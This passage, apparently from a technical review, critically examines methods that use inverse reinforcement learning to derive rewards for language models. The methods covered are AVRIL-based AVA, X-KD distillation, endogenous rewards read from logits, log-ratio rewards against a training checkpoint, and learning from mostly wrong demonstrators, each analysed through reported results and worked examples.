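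The row without the IRL terms has no duplicate. Dropping the KL to the prior and the λ term together lowers accuracy by 0.8 to 9.5 points, to below the Bradley–Terry baseline in all six columns. This is the best evidence that AVRIL's terms help, but it does not show which of the two matters. It is also unclear what trained the reward head in this test. According to Cai and colleagues, only the likelihood terms remained, and these do not involve the reward, yet the accuracies are well above chance. According to the preprint's checklist, the experiments include no measures of variation or significance tests.

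Cai and colleagues also used the rewards to improve a larger model, Llama-2-7b-chat. In one test, the model wrote several responses and each reward model picked the best. AVA-p's picks beat Bradley–Terry's by 28.8% to 28.6% on harmlessness, 13.2% to 10.7% on helpfulness and 34.6% to 30.9% on summaries, and the rest were ties. When the language model was instead trained by reinforcement learning on each reward, the two resulting models tied in 97.2% of the helpfulness comparisons. AVA can also train the language model directly, but it then barely differed from DPO (direct preference optimisation), which fits a model to preferences without a separate reward model. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation.

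### X-KD: the same terms in distillation

Knowledge distillation trains a small student model to reproduce the output of a larger teacher. *X-KD* adds AVRIL's KL and λ terms to this process to try to recover the reward the teacher originally learned from, so that the student can learn from it too.

Recovering a reward is a little odd as an aim for the models in the main experiments. The teacher was a T5 model trained to imitate reference texts, so it never had a reward apart from the likelihood of those texts. In most of the experiments the teacher's token probabilities are also available, and their logarithms already form a reward that explains them, so there is no need to infer one.

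Cai and Yuan added the terms to three forms of distillation. Sequence-level distillation trains the student on text the teacher generated, and supervised distillation matches the teacher's token probabilities on reference texts. Generalised distillation also matches the teacher's token probabilities, but partly on text the student generated, and it uses a Jensen–Shannon divergence. Each cell in the table gives the score of a 77-million-parameter student without the extra terms and then with them.

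| Distillation method | Summaries (XSum, ROUGE-2) | Translation (WMT14, BLEU) | Arithmetic (GSM8k, % correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level | 13.30 → 13.36 | 26.15 → 26.23 | 8.94 → 9.32 |
| Supervised | 13.38 → 13.45 | 26.10 → 26.63 | 9.17 → 10.53 |
| Generalised | 13.62 → 13.81 | 26.61 → 26.73 | 12.35 → 12.35 |

Eight of the nine scores improve, but most of the gains are small. GSM8k has 1,319 test problems, so an accuracy of around 12% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. MiniLLM, a competing method that uses reinforcement learning, scored 12.50. With the best distillation method, the extra terms gave no gain in arithmetic, which Cai and Yuan attribute to the student's limited capacity. A student with 250 million parameters improved from 13.48 to 13.63, or about two more problems solved.

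All these experiments use λ = 0.001. On XSum, Cai and Yuan varied λ from 0 to 0.002 and found that every version of the method did best at 0.001. They list sensitivity to λ as a limitation. The XSum scores come from the validation set, so if the sweep used the same set, the reported XSum gain is somewhat overstated.

### What X-KD's Q-function can express

The λ term needs Q-values, and the natural choice would be the student's logits. X-KD instead takes the finished probabilities p(a|s) and applies a second softmax to them:

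Q(s,a) = ln[ exp(τ′p(a|s)) / Σ exp(τ′p(v|s)) ] = τ′p(a|s) − ln Z(s),

where the sum Z(s) runs over all tokens v. The main experiments set τ′ = 1. AVA uses the same formula when it starts from a pretrained language model, with a temperature that the user can tune.

The normaliser Z(s) is almost constant. T5 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and nearly all of them have a probability close to zero, so each adds almost exactly 1 to the sum. If all tokens are equally likely, Z is about 32,001. If one token is certain, Z is 31,999 + e, or about 32,001.7. The logarithm of Z therefore stays within about 0.00002 of 10.3735, and Q is effectively the token's probability minus a constant.

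X-KD also sets γ = 1 and, like AVRIL, uses the recorded next action. The TD value is then

δ ≈ p(this token) − p(next token).

When we add these values over a response, every probability in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first token's probability minus the last token's remains. Suppose that two four-token responses differ in how likely their second token is:

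| Token probabilities | TD values | Sum of TD values | Log-probability of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | −0.20, −0.10, −0.05 | −0.35 | −0.89 |
| 0.6, 0.05, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.55, −0.85, −0.05 | −0.35 | −3.66 |

The second response contains a token to which the student assigns very low probability, but its total is the same. The first token even appears to have a high reward because an unlikely token follows it.

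The reward head does not see the next token, so if it generalises well it learns the average TD value instead. When next tokens follow the student's own probabilities, the average is

r(s,a) ≈ p(a|s) − Σ p(v|s′)².

This reward does depend on the middle of the response. Its sum over the response measures how much more predictable each token was than the student's typical choice at that point, so it still reflects only the student's own confidence. It also barely distinguishes unlikely tokens from extremely unlikely ones, since probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 give Q-values only 0.0099 apart, while their logarithms differ by 4.6.

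Q is also inconsistent with the student's policy. If the student assigns a token probability 1, a Boltzmann policy with these Q-values and β = 1 assigns it probability 0.000085. Cai and Yuan call the formula a non-strict inversion of the Boltzmann policy. An exact inversion is Q(s,a) = ln p(a|s), plus any function of the state.

The small λ limits the reward further. With a standard normal prior and TD values δ between −1 and 1, λ = 0.001 gives a mean reward between −0.001 and 0.001 and a variance between 0.999 and 1, so the learned reward distribution is nearly identical to the prior. The student receives a penalty of about λδ²/2, which is at most 0.0005 per token and 0.032 over the 64-token limit.

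The published sweeps are hard to reconcile with the claim that the penalty causes the gain. Cai and Yuan also lowered τ′ from 1 to 0.1, which makes the TD values ten times smaller and the penalty a hundred times smaller. If the claim were right, this should remove nearly all of the gain, just as setting λ to zero does, but the results stayed stable and above the baselines. The gain may come from run-to-run variation, or from training the reward head if it shares layers with the student.

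The second softmax also enters AVA's likelihood term, where it has another effect. At a temperature of 1, training maximises the probability of each demonstrated token instead of its logarithm. The gradient on the logit of a token with probability 0.01 is then a hundred times smaller than in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so tokens that the model rates as unlikely have little effect on training. AVA-d's clearest win was over supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, by 58.1% to 34.7%. The changed likelihood, rather than the reward, could explain part of that result.

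### Rewards read from the logits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, use a language model's logits as soft Q-values and solve the soft Bellman equation for the reward, without further training. They call the result an endogenous reward and argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains one.

The algebra is correct, but a response's total reward is just its log-probability plus a term for the prompt. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations cannot determine the true reward. The question is how useful log-probability is as a score.

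RM-Bench is a set of response pairs in which the better answer is known. On this benchmark, log-probabilities from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified the better answer in 70.2% of cases, compared with 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained on preferences. The log-probabilities were more accurate on chat (84.7% against 69.5%) but less accurate on mathematics (56.7% against 60.6%). These results don't show that preference data are unnecessary, because instruction-tuned models have usually had some preference training.

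A prompt can change which responses the reward ranks higher. The model's preferences matched academic preferences on 76.9% of pairs when it was instructed to answer as an academic would. Agreement on the same pairs fell to 30.4% with an instruction suited to entertainment. In IRL terms, the prompt selects which demonstrator the model imitates.

Li, Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on its endogenous reward, which comes from the model's own probabilities. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. Training changed the model because the objective left out the entropy bonus. The original model is already optimal for the objective with an entropy bonus at the original temperature, so training on that objective could not have improved it.

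The effect is to sharpen the distribution. Suppose that training maximises the log-probability under the original model π₀, minus κ times the KL from π₀. The solution is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 + 1/κ).

The experiment used a coefficient of κ = 0.01, which gives an exponent of 101, so the most probable response gets almost all the probability. The training algorithm also rescales rewards within groups of responses, so this exponent is only a guide. Sharpening helps when the model's most probable answer is better than its typical one. In an example from Li, Xu and colleagues, the original model failed to solve a problem and drifted into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one gave a short, clear solution. They sampled both models at a temperature of 0.6. Comparing the trained model with the original sampled at a much lower temperature would show how much of the gain requires reinforcement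 learning.

They also prove that the new model's shortfall from the demonstrator grows at most in proportion to the response length H, while their bound for the original model grows with H². If every token's log-probability is within ε of the demonstrator's, a response's estimated total reward is wrong by at most Hε, apart from the prompt term. Choosing the best response under the estimated reward then loses at most 2Hε. However, ε is the largest error over all tokens and all possible texts. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so no shortfall can exceed H, and 2Hε is informative only when ε is below 0.5. A model would need to be that accurate even for the rarest tokens. A smaller upper bound also doesn't prove that the new model is better.

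Li, Xu and colleagues point out that repeating the procedure brings no further gain, because the trained model is already optimal for the reward that its own logits imply.

### Rewards relative to an earlier checkpoint

Log-probability is a flawed training reward because every additional token lowers the total. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each score −1.05, and a hundred score −10.5. Without an entropy bonus, the model learns to stop early. The bonus would offset the penalty on length because longer responses offer more choices.

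Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, avoid the problem by comparing two versions of the same model. They start from a proof that supervised fine-tuning is IQ-Learn with γ = 1 and no penalty on the reward, and conclude that fine-tuning learns a reward for every token. But IQ-Learn without a penalty is only behavioural cloning, so the recoverable reward is just the log-policy up to shaping. They then subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

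r(s,a) = ln π_final(a|s) − ln π_half(a|s).

This is the log-ratio reward of coherent soft imitation learning, with the checkpoint as the reference policy. It can be positive or negative, so a response no longer scores lower just because it is longer. But the subtraction depends on the action, so it isn't potential shaping, and it changes which responses are best. Suppose the second half of training raises one response's probability from 0.30 to 0.33 and another's from 0.01 to 0.02. The log-policy is higher for the first response, but the log-ratio is higher for the second, whose probability doubled. The log-ratio reward measures what the model was still learning late in training, which may not be what the demonstrators valued most.

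Li, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further with this reward on the same prompts. GPT-4o compared the final models' responses with those of the fine-tuned models. The table gives the final models' win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| Reward | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
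|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio to the halfway checkpoint | 60.6 | 57.3 | 61.0 | 66.7 |
| Log-policy with the value terms | 58.8 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 63.5 |
| Log-policy alone | 49.8 | 46.6 | 44.5 | 50.6 |

The reference makes a large difference. The log-policy alone brought no real improvement for any model, unlike in the mathematics experiment of Li, Xu and colleagues. Sharpening is probably more useful when a question has one right answer. The stronger KL penalty in that experiment (0.01, compared with 0.00001 here) may also have limited the drift towards short responses.

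The second and third rows differ by 8 to 13 points. They should be similar, because Li, Vu and colleagues prove that adding the value terms leaves the expected training gradient unchanged. The gap may come from noisy gradients, responses cut off before their end marker, or a checkpoint baseline that remained in the second variant.

The halfway checkpoint worked best, because an early one makes the rewards noisy and a late one leaves almost no difference to learn from. Giving the whole reward at the end of the response has the same expected gradient as giving it token by token, but the token-level version did better for all four models on AlpacaEval. For Mistral-7B, the end-of-response version won 46.6% of comparisons. When Li, Vu and colleagues changed a correct overtime rate of 1.2 to 2.2 in one worked answer, the token-level reward dropped at the wrong digit.

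Their theoretical support for the recovered reward is weaker. One theorem bounds the error in the reward by 1/μ times the error in the learner's visit frequencies, where μ measures the curvature of the penalty on the reward. The equivalence with fine-tuning holds only without this penalty, so μ is zero and the bound is infinite. The proof also implies that the reward at the solution is the one that minimises the penalty, regardless of the demonstrations. For a squared penalty, that reward is zero everywhere.

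*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* finds that implicit rewards, which are computed from a language model's own probabilities, tend to generalise worse than explicit rewards, which come from a linear head on the model's internal representations. This happens even when both use the same training data, loss function and language model, and especially on data unlike the training set. The finding favours designs with a separate reward head, such as AVA's, over rewards read from logits.

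### Demonstrators who are mostly wrong

All these methods assume that frequent behaviour is good. Kim and colleagues tested a language model on demonstrations for which this assumption fails. The task is to solve arithmetic problems by calling up to five tools in sequence (add, subtract, multiply, divide and power). Each of five simulated demonstrators knows how to use a different tool and makes an incorrect call whenever a problem needs another.

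Their method replaces the likelihood with limits on how far each demonstrator may fall short of optimal behaviour. In its general form, training minimises

−(demonstrators' average return − baseline's return) + λ_sub × (violations of the limits) + λ_bell × (violations of v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)]).

The baseline is a policy that the user believes is worse than the demonstrators, such as the pretrained model. The last term penalises a state value only when it is lower than an available action would justify. For the language-model test, Kim and colleagues used a version that learns advantages, the differences between action values and state values, instead of a separate reward and value function.

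The experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with an extra output head and measured how often it scored a correct sequence of calls above one with a small error. Averaged over experiments with one to five demonstrators, the new method scored the correct sequence higher 70.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for maximum-entropy IRL. A constant reward would score 50%, so maximum-entropy IRL learned to prefer the mistakes. The new method improved from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five, even though each additional demonstrator was as poor as the others.

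The improvement relies on limits on each demonstrator's shortfall and a baseline known to be worse, neither of which the demonstrations provide. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while watching validation performance. The experiment scored prepared pairs of responses and did not train a policy on the learned reward, so it does not show whether a model optimising that reward would learn to use all five tools.
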